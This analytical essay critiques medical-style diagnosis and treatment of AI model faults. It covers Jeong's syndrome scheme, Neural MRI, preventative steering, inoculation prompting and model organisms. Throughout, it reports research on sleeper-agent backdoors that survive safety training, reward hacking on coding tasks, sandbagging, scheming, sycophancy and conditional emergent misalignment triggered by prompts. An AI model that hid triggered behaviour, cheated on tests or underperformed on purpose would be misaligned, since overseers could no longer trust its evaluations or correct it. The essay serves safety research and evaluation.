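| Resilience | How well performance holds up under stress | Tough or Brittle |

An AICT model is anchored, independent, connected and tough, one of 2⁴ = 16 types. Reducing scores to letters discards a lot of information. If the cut-off were 50, a model scoring 51 would get the same letter as one scoring 95 but a different letter from one scoring 49.

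### The Mistral diagnosis

The first model Jeong diagnosed was Mistral 7B. In the survival game Agora-12, its results depended heavily on its persona, and it wrote elaborate speeches while its energy ran out. Jeong classified this as a form of Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome, then withdrew the diagnosis. A cardiologist would not diagnose heart disease solely from an irregular heartbeat in a patient running on a treadmill, and Agora-12 similarly put the model under stress. Jeong now describes Mistral's behaviour as a trait that makes the model vulnerable under certain conditions.

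The withdrawal was justified. Boorse argues in *Boundaries of Disease* that high blood pressure and high cholesterol are not true diseases, though they may justify treatment. A model that fails under unusual instructions may likewise need a safeguard without having a disorder.

The rest of the scheme does not fully reflect the correction. Jeong still cites Mistral as the index case of Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome, and the prototype for Canalization Rigidity Disorder is Claude Haiku, whose stability Jeong considers functional rather than pathological. So the leading examples of two of the five syndromes are models that Jeong does not consider ill. Jeong also gives two different lists of conditions that turn a trait into a disorder. One requires harm, while the other instead includes a comparison with the model's own baseline.

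Jeong acknowledges a deeper problem, which is that Agora-12 compared four models without establishing what is normal. A medical laboratory typically sets a normal range by testing at least 120 healthy people and taking the middle 95 per cent of results. By design, 5 per cent of healthy people fall outside it. Someone healthy who takes 20 independent tests therefore has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

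chance of at least one abnormal result. A scan that checks thousands of parts of a network would find something unusual in almost any model.

To set a normal range for AI, researchers would first have to decide which models are healthy and which population to use. Boorse can use the species, but a thousand copies of one model count only once, and models from different families have different designs. Typical behavior may also be bad. Jeong cites a 2026 study in which only a small minority of models consistently resisted sycophancy across clinical situations. A normal range based on those models would include sycophancy.

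The alternative is to compare a model with an identical copy that has not had the experience under study, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recommend in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* This method is excellent for detecting changes, but it can't reveal a fault the model already had before that experience.

### Agreement and validity

Psychiatrists have spent decades trying to make their diagnoses consistent. Around 1970, hospital psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than those in London, and a joint study attributed most of the difference to how the doctors diagnosed rather than to the patients. In 1980, the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) introduced explicit criteria so that doctors would agree more often. Jeong adopted the same format and expected the same benefit, but had applied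 the criteria to only one case.

A diagnosis is reliable if diagnosticians agree on it, and valid if it also identifies a real disorder. The DSM listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Even if psychiatrists had agreed perfectly about which of their patients were gay, that would not have been evidence that those patients were ill. Psychiatrists still disagree about what a disorder is. In *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, Wakefield criticises Allen Frances, who led the work on the DSM's fourth edition, for denying that judgements of disorder rest on any coherent concept.

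Watson and Hessami tested the reliability of their categories with 12 colleagues, who read descriptions of 20 real incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, 83.8 per cent of their answers matched the most popular one. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the raters' own answers determined which was most popular. Twelve people choosing at random among three options would match it about 48 per cent of the time. For one pair of experts, Watson and Hessami also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

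κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two agreed, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The result was 0.70. If p_e was 1/3, they agreed on 16 of the 20 incidents.

Some of the descriptions revealed the answer. One quoted researchers' conclusion that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the answer options defined a diagnosis in almost the same words. The raters also could not answer that a model had no disorder. In one incident, a caching error showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Any diagnosis would have been wrong there, even if all the raters had agreed on it, because the fault was in ordinary software outside the model.

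*M-CARE* aims for validity by classifying conditions by their causes. Its example is intermittent fever, which malaria, typhoid and heart infections can all produce but which needs a different treatment in each case. Its largest group contains seven conditions that it attributes to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. But five of the seven come from the agent Hazel_OC, whose underlying model is unspecified. Without knowing how that model was trained, nobody can establish that this kind of training caused the agent's behaviour. Hazel_OC accounts for eight of the 20 cases in the collection.

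### Neural MRI as a form of imaging

Jeong has also built a working tool, Neural MRI, whose five scans are named after types of medical imaging, though only some of the names reflect a real similarity.

| Scan | In a hospital | In Neural MRI | How well they correspond |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Shows anatomy through contrast between tissues | Lists layers, attention heads and numbers of weights | A new name for reading the design |
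| T2 | Shows fluid and swelling | Calculates the average, spread and size of weights | Mostly a new name, since no one has linked these statistics to particular faults |
| fMRI | Tracks blood oxygen during a task as a sign of brain activity | Records activations while the model processes a prompt | A real correspondence |
| DTI | Maps nerve fibres from the movement of water | Alters internal activity and measures the effect on the output | A real technique, but more like disabling part of a brain |
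| FLAIR | Suppresses the signal from fluid so that lesions stand out | Combines several scores for unusual activity | A new name, since nothing is suppressed |

Neural MRI's fMRI scan and the hospital version both compare activity across tasks, but neither can show that an active part is necessary. Neural MRI records activity directly, while hospital fMRI infers it from blood flow. Neural MRI's DTI scan can show that a part matters because it intervenes in the model, using the same causal tracing that helped researchers find where models store facts.

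Jeong chose Gemma-2-2B as the healthy baseline and scanned it with the prompt "The capital of France is". The automatic report included a warning about the model's weights, and its anomaly scores were elevated, but Jeong judged both normal for such a model. Llama and Qwen models then showed quite different patterns of activity. Jeong recognises that either Gemma or Llama looks abnormal when the other is the standard.

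In another test, 30 separate disturbances to Gemma's components never changed its most probable next word after "The capital of France is". That word was "a", which is a reasonable continuation and had a probability of 20.7 per cent, not "Paris". Jeong took the stability as a sign of robustness, but it is not evidence that the model recalls the capital reliably. Even the simplest scan needs checking, because it counted 3.2 billion weights, while Google's description of the model gives about 2.6 billion. The scan probably counted a table of 590 million weights twice.

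Radiologists learned what tumours look like by comparing scans with the results of operations and autopsies. Neural MRI has no comparable record of confirmed faults, and Jeong accepts that it can't diagnose a model by itself. Yet Jeong suggests that if a model behaves badly and its internal state looks normal, the cause is probably its instructions. That inference is unsafe, because a model trained to give harmful advice may also have unremarkable weight statistics. *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?* reviews Wakefield's similar argument that a mind can malfunction in a healthy brain, which philosophers often compare to faulty software on working hardware.

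### Models' reports about themselves

Patients can tell doctors about pain that no scan detects. Their reports are useful evidence because the condition they describe normally helps cause the reports. *M-CARE* includes a model's own account in each case report but ranks self-reported observations at its lowest level of evidence.

A language model's report may have a different cause. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a 2025 experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 first scored in the range for little or no anxiety. A description of a traumatic event, such as a car accident, raised its score to the high range, and a relaxation text then brought it partway down. Published writing often describes how people feel after such events, so the model could have produced these scores just by continuing the text plausibly.

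To test this explanation, Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. The experiment's results could therefore reflect either an anxiety-like state or a good guess about how people would answer. The predictions missed two results. In the original study, a vacuum-cleaner manual meant as a neutral control had also lowered the score, but the effect did not recur when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four models. In the new runs, the relaxation texts lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than any prediction. Schulz and Scheuber don't regard either result as evidence of an anxiety-like state, but they see the second as a lead for research into that model's internal workings.

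An audit of 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them found that none had ruled out the possibility that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) argues that a model's reports are not enough, and that researchers should find the relevant computations inside the model, show that they have the same structure in different settings, and show that they produce the behaviour.

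Neuropsychologists have ways to check whether a patient's answers are honest. In a memory test with 50 questions and two options for each, someone who remembers nothing should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 15 or fewer by guessing is about 0.3 per cent, so a score that low suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. The same test could expose a model that hides its knowledge by choosing too many wrong answers, but not one that deliberately gets about half right.

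Self-reports are most useful when someone can check them. Hazel_OC reported that it received 312 instructions in 30 days and asked no clarifying questions about the 76 that were ambiguous. Its operator could confirm this from the logs. The agent also suggested that its training had penalised signs of uncertainty. It had not observed its training, and this explanation is common in writing about language models, so the suggestion is only weak evidence of why it asked no questions.

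### The warning from ape-language research

Scientists have misread human-like behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such examples without working out how often impressive combinations would occur by chance.

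The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to beg repeatedly for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies of AI scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked proper controls or a clear theory, and described models as if they had beliefs and desires. They don't deny that AI systems could scheme.

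The same criticisms apply to some AI case reports. Jeong describes a subagent that had just read posts about changing identity and wrote of "genuinely" recognising its own experience in them. The posts may have prompted this answer, much as Nim's trainers prompted Nim. Researchers could test this by having copies of the subagent read posts on other subjects and counting how often they also wrote of recognising their own experience.

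Controls help only if they rule out the ordinary explanation. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which models underperformed on tests after researchers told them to, a result that simple obedience could explain. Obedience could also explain the best-supported case in *M-CARE*, "Shell-Induced Behavioral Override". When researchers added competitive instructions to a game, a model's rate of cooperation fell from 95 to 20 per cent, a drop of 0.75 on *M-CARE*'s index. In chess the index was only 0.10, so the experiments do help show where instructions matter most. But *M-CARE* classifies the change as a pathology, even though a developer who told the model to compete would be more concerned if it kept cooperating.

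## Treatments, trials and laboratory models

Diagnosing a fault in an AI model is useful mainly if it helps someone decide how to correct it. Medicine has a vocabulary for treatments, trials to test whether they work, and laboratory animals for studying diseases before treating people. AI researchers have borrowed all three.

### From prompt changes to surgery

Jeong sorts treatments by the part of the system they change:

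| Treatment | What changes | Medical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shell Therapy | Instructions, memory, tools or surroundings | Lifestyle change or behavioural therapy |
| Targeted Core Therapy | A few chosen weights | A drug that binds to one receptor |
| Systemic Core Therapy | Potentially all the weights, through fine-tuning | Chemotherapy |
| Architectural Intervention | The network's structure, such as its layers | Surgery |

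Jeong recommends starting with Shell Therapy when the cause lies in the instructions or the environment. This is sensible because a new prompt takes little effort to try and is easy to withdraw. But a treatment's place in the table doesn't show how much it will change behaviour. In Agora-12, a new persona cut Mistral's survival rate by 80 percentage points, while fine-tuning sometimes changes very little.

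The medical labels are also misleading about permanence, because a developer who kept the original file can undo any of these treatments completely, while a surgeon can't put back a kidney removed last year. "Chemotherapy" is a particularly poor label. The drugs typically attack dividing cells, including healthy ones, so doctors expect some harm at any effective dose. By contrast, the narrow fine-tuning described earlier damaged some models badly and others hardly at all.

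Jeong would eventually like treatments to target pathways instead of places. ACE inhibitors, for example, ease the heart's workload by blocking an enzyme that helps raise blood pressure. The proposed equivalent for an overly compliant model is to lower its "Shell Permeability", the share of its valid actions that follow its instructions. But that number only summarises behaviour, so it could show whether a treatment had worked without identifying anything inside the model to block.

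### Instruction tuning in three model families

Jeong's main evidence about treatment is a comparison of models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a text predictor to follow requests. The models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Jeong gave each version the prompt "The capital of France is" and disturbed eight of its components, one at a time, by setting a component's output to zero, amplifying it or replacing it with its average. A disturbance counted as a failure if it changed the most probable next token. For the original Gemma model, Jeong used the 30 disturbances from the earlier Neural MRI test.

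| Family | Answer before tuning | Failures before | Answer after tuning | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | "a" (20.7%) | 0 of 30 | "Paris" (20.2%) | 8 of 24 |
| Llama | "Paris" (24.4%) | 4 of 24 | "Paris" (69.8%) | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen | "Paris" (45.1%) | 3 of 24 | "Paris" (51.1%) | 3 of 24 |

Jeong attributes the pattern to what each model could already do before tuning. Tuning created Gemma's route to the fact from nothing, which left it fragile. It strengthened a weak route in Llama and had little to add in Qwen. Jeong calls Gemma's fragility iatrogenic, the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

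A test of accuracy alone would have missed these differences, since all three tuned models answer "Paris". But the number of failures also depends on how close the second-best answer is. In the tuned Gemma model, a shift of only 0.042 in the scores was enough to change the answer, so another token must have been almost as probable as "Paris". In the tuned Llama model, no other token can have a probability above 30.2 per cent, so the gap in scores is at least

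ln(69.8 / 30.2) ≈ 0.84

or 20 times as large. The same amount of internal damage could therefore change Gemma's answer and not Llama's. Llama's improvement is also too small to mean much. If six failures fell at random between two versions of a model, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur about two-thirds of the time.

Jeong describes the result as one treatment with three outcomes, but Google, Meta and Alibaba each tuned their own models with their own data and methods. The outcomes may therefore differ because the treatments differed, not because the original models did. A fairer study would train all three original models on the same instructions and test many facts. It could also check the claim that scans of an original model predict how tuning will affect it. So far, that claim rests on an explanation fitted to the same three model families.

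Some weaknesses survived tuning. Disabling one block in Llama's first layer lowered the score by 17.6 before tuning and 17.4 after. Disabling a different first-layer block in Qwen lowered it by 18.3 before and 18.1 after. Jeong concludes that the architecture causes these weaknesses and that no amount of training can fix them. But the tuned models started from the original models' weights, so pretraining could equally be the cause. Researchers could test this by training the same architecture from new random weights and checking whether the same block becomes indispensable.

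### Steering as a vaccine

Some training methods aim to prevent a fault rather than treat it. In 2025 Anthropic compared one of them, preventative steering, to a vaccine. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues had identified "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or hallucination, the tendency to make things up. To find one, researchers subtract the model's average activity when it doesn't show the trait from its average activity when it does.

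The obvious way to use v is to subtract it while the model is answering. Preventative steering instead adds it during fine-tuning on data that might teach the trait. If h is the model's internal state at one layer, the training program replaces it with

h + c·v

where c sets the strength. Once training ends, the program stops adding v.

Adding an unwanted trait by steering during training reduces how much of that trait the weights learn. Suppose one number measured flattery, the model started at 1, and the training answers scored 5. Ordinary training would push the model to 5. If steering adds 4, the model already matches the data, so gradient descent has no error to correct, and flattery returns to 1 when the steering stops. If steering adds only 3, the weights learn the remaining 1, and the model ends at 2 when the steering stops.

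Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that the protection was only partial. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the models' scores for those traits from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. With the strongest steering, the sycophancy score was about 28 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, but 60 and 76 per cent for the two Qwen models. Hallucination scores stayed at 70 per cent or above in all three. The models' general knowledge hardly changed.

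Steering also had side effects on safety. When Tang and colleagues steered against hallucination, the success rate of one set of harmful requests fell from 61 to 22 per cent for Llama and from 91 to 6 per cent for the larger Qwen model. Much of this drop may have just undone damage from the hallucination data, which had made the models far more willing to comply. Steering against sycophancy made the larger Qwen model safer on one test, but on another it raised compliance with unsafe requests from 42 to 59 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

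### Inoculation prompting

Two teams published a simpler method in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it with a harmless pair of habits:

1. They rewrote the answers to mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters.
2. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example.
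3. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples.
4. They removed the instruction and asked unrelated questions.

The model answered in English, often in capitals. It had learned the habit that the instruction didn't mention, but little of the other one.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. A toy calculation shows how this could work. When there are two possible answers, training raises the score of the one in the training data by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is that answer's current probability. If a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.1, so training raises the score by only about a tenth as much.

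Some of their experiments support this explanation. An instruction that described the model's code as subtly faulty reduced emergent misalignment, but a very similar one that left out the faults did not. The team also trained a Qwen model to speak Spanish whenever it was told "You are Bob". Afterwards, that sentence worked as an inoculation against Spanish, though a matching association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

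Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on practical faults. They trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that passed the visible test case without solving the problem. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Presumably it had learned from the examples how to write valid code, but not to cheat.

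In four of five cases, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, the prompts drew out no cheating before training but still reduced it afterwards. The explanation based on surprise fits this result only if the prompts made cheating more probable without making it common enough to appear in the model's answers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that prompts intended to draw out harmful behaviour often failed to do so, perhaps because the model refused.

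Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change its effect. Wichers and colleagues reduced sycophancy with the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct", but it became much less effective when they replaced "Behave" with "Respond".

### Whether the model becomes immune

A vaccine presents the immune system with a harmless form or fragment of a germ. Immune cells that recognise it multiply, and some of them survive as memory cells. If the real germ arrives later, these cells help the immune system respond faster than it would have without the vaccine. The protection therefore depends on learned recognition and lasts after the injection.

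Neither training method has a counterpart to this mechanism. Steering and inoculation prompts limit what a model learns from harmful data while they are in place, much as a lead apron protects someone from X-rays only while they wear it. Nothing in the proposed mechanism would protect an "inoculated" model if a developer later fine-tuned it on harmful data without the prompt.

Using the inoculation prompt again after training can even bring the fault back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life. The model identified as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked its name in the format those answers used. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." This suppressed the persona in nine of them, but those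 nine identified as Hitler almost every time when the prompt included the instruction again. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back up to 90 per cent of the time in some models, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger it.

With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the new wording was very close to the original. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers are prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts did, which may help explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token in its inoculation prompts, and every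 related cue it tested still increased misalignment.

Animal learning is a closer comparison than immunity. A rat that has learned to fear a tone in one cage, and then learned in another cage that the tone is harmless, often becomes afraid again when it returns to the first cage. Psychologists call this renewal. Dubiński and colleagues observed something similar after training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41 per cent, when it had to answer in a code template. Knowing about renewal can help testers because it suggests looking for a fault that seems to have gone in settings that resemble the original training, which they might not do if they thought of the model as "inoculated".

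### Testing what nobody fully understands

Developers can use a method before they know why it works, as doctors often do. Aspirin had been on sale for more than 70 years when John Vane showed in 1971 how it acts. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that AI in medicine should likewise be judged by testing how well it performs rather than by demanding an explanation of every decision.

Ratti and Zuchowski restate London's argument in terms of three features that drugs and machine learning share. Knowledge of both consists largely of associations and owes little to theory, and their mechanisms are often hidden. Medicine manages the resulting risks with trials. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who receives the drug. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a large enough difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug.

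The three shared features don't prove that trials will work equally well for AI. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore treat the comparison as a generative analogy, which carries over a method, and ask what that method is. They start from an idea that London developed with Jonathan Kimmelman. A molecule that cures at one dose can kill at another, so trials produce information about how to use a drug as well as the drug itself. London and Kimmelman call this information an intervention ensemble. It covers the treatment (such as dose and timing), the population (such as age and diagnosis) and the outcome (what doctors measure, and for how long).

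Ratti and Zuchowski propose an equivalent for AI, the learning ensemble, which also has three parts:

- **Boundaries of reliability:** the data, equipment and users for which the developers built the system.
- **Performance:** how often it errs, for which groups of people, and why the developers chose those measures.
- **Function:** what the system outputs, what people will use the output for, and whether it suits that purpose.

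A good ensemble supports two kinds of reliability. Ensemble-reliability means that the system works consistently in the conditions its developers built and tested it for. Use-reliability means that it also works in a new setting. A hospital can judge use-reliability by comparing its own patients and equipment with those in the record.

A well-known system for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows why the record must include function. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them aggressively. Suppose 20 per cent of patients with asthma would die with ordinary care but 5 per cent die with intensive care, and that 10 per cent of other patients die. The system would correctly predict fewer deaths among patients with asthma under existing treatment. But to decide who needs intensive care, a hospital has to know each patient's risk without it. A hospital that used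 the system's predictions instead would deny intensive care to the people who benefit most.

High accuracy can also come from faulty data. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a 2020 study that reported microbial signatures for 32 types of cancer, with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy. A 2023 reanalysis found that errors in the data invalidated the result. The study had classified some human DNA as microbial, and some of the supposed cancer microbes had never been reported in people. A careful record of where the data came from could have raised doubts much earlier.

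Jeong suggests that identical copies could make trials of AI more rigorous than trials of drugs. This is true of a treatment's effects on the model. But a trial of whether a diagnostic system helps patients still has to compare patients or hospitals, and copying the model doesn't make them more alike.

London's argument is strongest for tools with a narrow purpose. A drug's label lists a few approved uses, but people use a general assistant for anything from homework to legal advice. A trial of the assistant as a mathematics tutor would provide little evidence about the quality of its legal advice, and users will keep finding new purposes that no trial covered.

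### When the product keeps changing

The main objection to treating AI like a drug is that a drug stays the same molecule, while a model and its uses change. As in the 30-day evaluation, the version in use may not be the one that was tested in the trial.

Keeping the model fixed only partly solves this problem. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a system that recognises COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. As the virus mutates and the typical symptoms change, the system becomes less accurate even though its weights stay the same. Drugs have this problem too. Penicillin is the same molecule that doctors used in the 1940s, but many bacteria now resist it. Both AI systems and drugs therefore need monitoring after approval.

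For changes to the product itself, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its medical device, and the FDA reviews them together. The plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining on images from a new scanner.
- **Modification protocol:** the data, training methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the update will reach users.
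- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

After approval, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the new version passes. Significant changes outside the plan still need the usual review. The FDA outlined the approach in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI-based devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

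Medicine has a precedent for approving a procedure for changing a product. Manufacturers regularly replace the virus strains in flu vaccines, and US regulators don't require a new trial of effectiveness each time. So the objection that medical products stay the same is not entirely correct.

A plan's value depends on its tests. Suppose the plan requires a program to detect at least 180 of 200 skin cancers, or 90 per cent. A version that really detects 88 per cent has about a 23 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company trains ten such versions and tests each on new images, the chance that at least one passes is more than 90 per cent. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or take the failures into account.

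These plans suit a diagnostic program whose maker can list the likely changes and measure the results. They are harder to apply to an agent that edits its own instructions, because nobody can list those edits in advance.

### What makes a good laboratory model

Before a new drug reaches a trial in people, researchers usually test it on animals. In 1984 the psychologist Paul Willner set out three ways to judge an animal model of depression, and researchers now apply them to other conditions:

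- **Face validity:** the animal's behaviour or symptoms resemble the patient's.
- **Construct validity:** the same kind of process causes them.
- **Predictive validity:** results in the animal, especially of treatments, predict results in people.

An animal model can do well on one kind of validity and badly on another. In the forced swim test, researchers put a rat in water and time how long it struggles before it floats. Many antidepressants make rats struggle longer, so the test has some predictive validity. But the drugs affect rats within a day, whereas patients often wait weeks for an effect, and floating may be a sensible way to save energy. A drug that works in a new way could fail this test and still help people.

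In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Jeong classifies this work as "experimental pathology". In a well-known example from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The hidden behaviour could survive several kinds of safety training.

Face validity is easy to achieve in AI because researchers can train a model to show almost any behaviour. A model trained on flattering answers will flatter people, but not necessarily for the same reason as a model that learned to flatter from human ratings.

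The 2026 paper *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides some evidence about construct validity. It compared three published model organisms that other researchers had made misaligned through narrow fine-tuning. On a measure of how far training had shifted their internal activity in a common direction, they scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of a similar kind. Training on bad financial advice also made harmful answers to medical questions more likely, and the reverse was true to a lesser degree.

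These organisms therefore seem to share a mechanism, so a finding about one may well apply to the others. But this doesn't show that a flaw that arose in ordinary training has the same mechanism. Similarly, strains of laboratory rat can closely resemble one another and still be poor models of people.

The way researchers create the flaw can also distort what they find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that conclusions about a model's internal workings depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. Julian Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activity even when it processes unrelated text. A method that seems to find the flaw in a model organism may therefore be detecting the fine-tuning instead. *How to train your model organism* recommends checking that an organism's internal activity and written reasoning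 look natural.

### Whether laboratory findings carry over

Model organisms are useful for comparing treatments because researchers know which flaw they put in. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models to have a flaw, used consistency methods to generate training answers from the flawed models, and trained the models on those answers. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) in 80 per cent of runs, and two reduced emergent misalignment in about 75 per cent. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, with improvements in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs. These percentages don't measure the size of the changes.

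One model organism can't represent every kind of flaw. A developer who had tested these methods only on models that cheat might have chosen a treatment that usually makes flattery worse. The study also left out runs in which the first round of training failed to produce the flaw, so its results apply to models that acquire flaws fairly easily.

Some model organisms come closer to realistic conditions, in which a few harmful examples are mixed with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent on ordinary questions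 but reached 25 per cent with a code template. These results suggest that a naturally acquired flaw could also escape standard tests.

The best evidence that this happens outside small experiments comes from a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training process, and the models learned to cheat on them. The researchers had first given the models information about ways to cheat, so the cheating did not arise completely naturally. But the models also misbehaved in other situations, which nobody had directly trained them to do. Dubiński and colleagues recount that safety training on conversations removed the misalignment from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

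The laboratory finding that tests can miss a flaw when they do not resemble the training that caused it therefore also held in Anthropic's setting. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment there by 75 to 90 per cent, and the company began using it to train Claude. The size of the effects is harder to compare, because Anthropic's tests did not include the inoculation prompt, which was often the strongest trigger in the smaller experiments.

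Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether differences in training could explain Anthropic's better results. Models in reinforcement learning learn from their own answers, while the models in most of the small experiments learned from answers written by other models. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, it gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time with the original prompt, compared with 21.6 per cent when it learned from another model's answers.

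Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included reasoning lowered the misalignment rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. Training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted lowered it to 6.3 per cent, so the reasoning text accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning.

A direct test of predictive validity would need flaws that nobody planted, such as the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. A company that kept the faulty checkpoint could try six treatments on it and on a model organism trained to flatter, then see whether the same treatment worked best on both. Even if the organism were useless as a guide, the results would match one time in six, so a single match would prove little. Matches for four separate flaws would be much stronger evidence,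 since the probability of getting all four by chance is 1 in 1,296.
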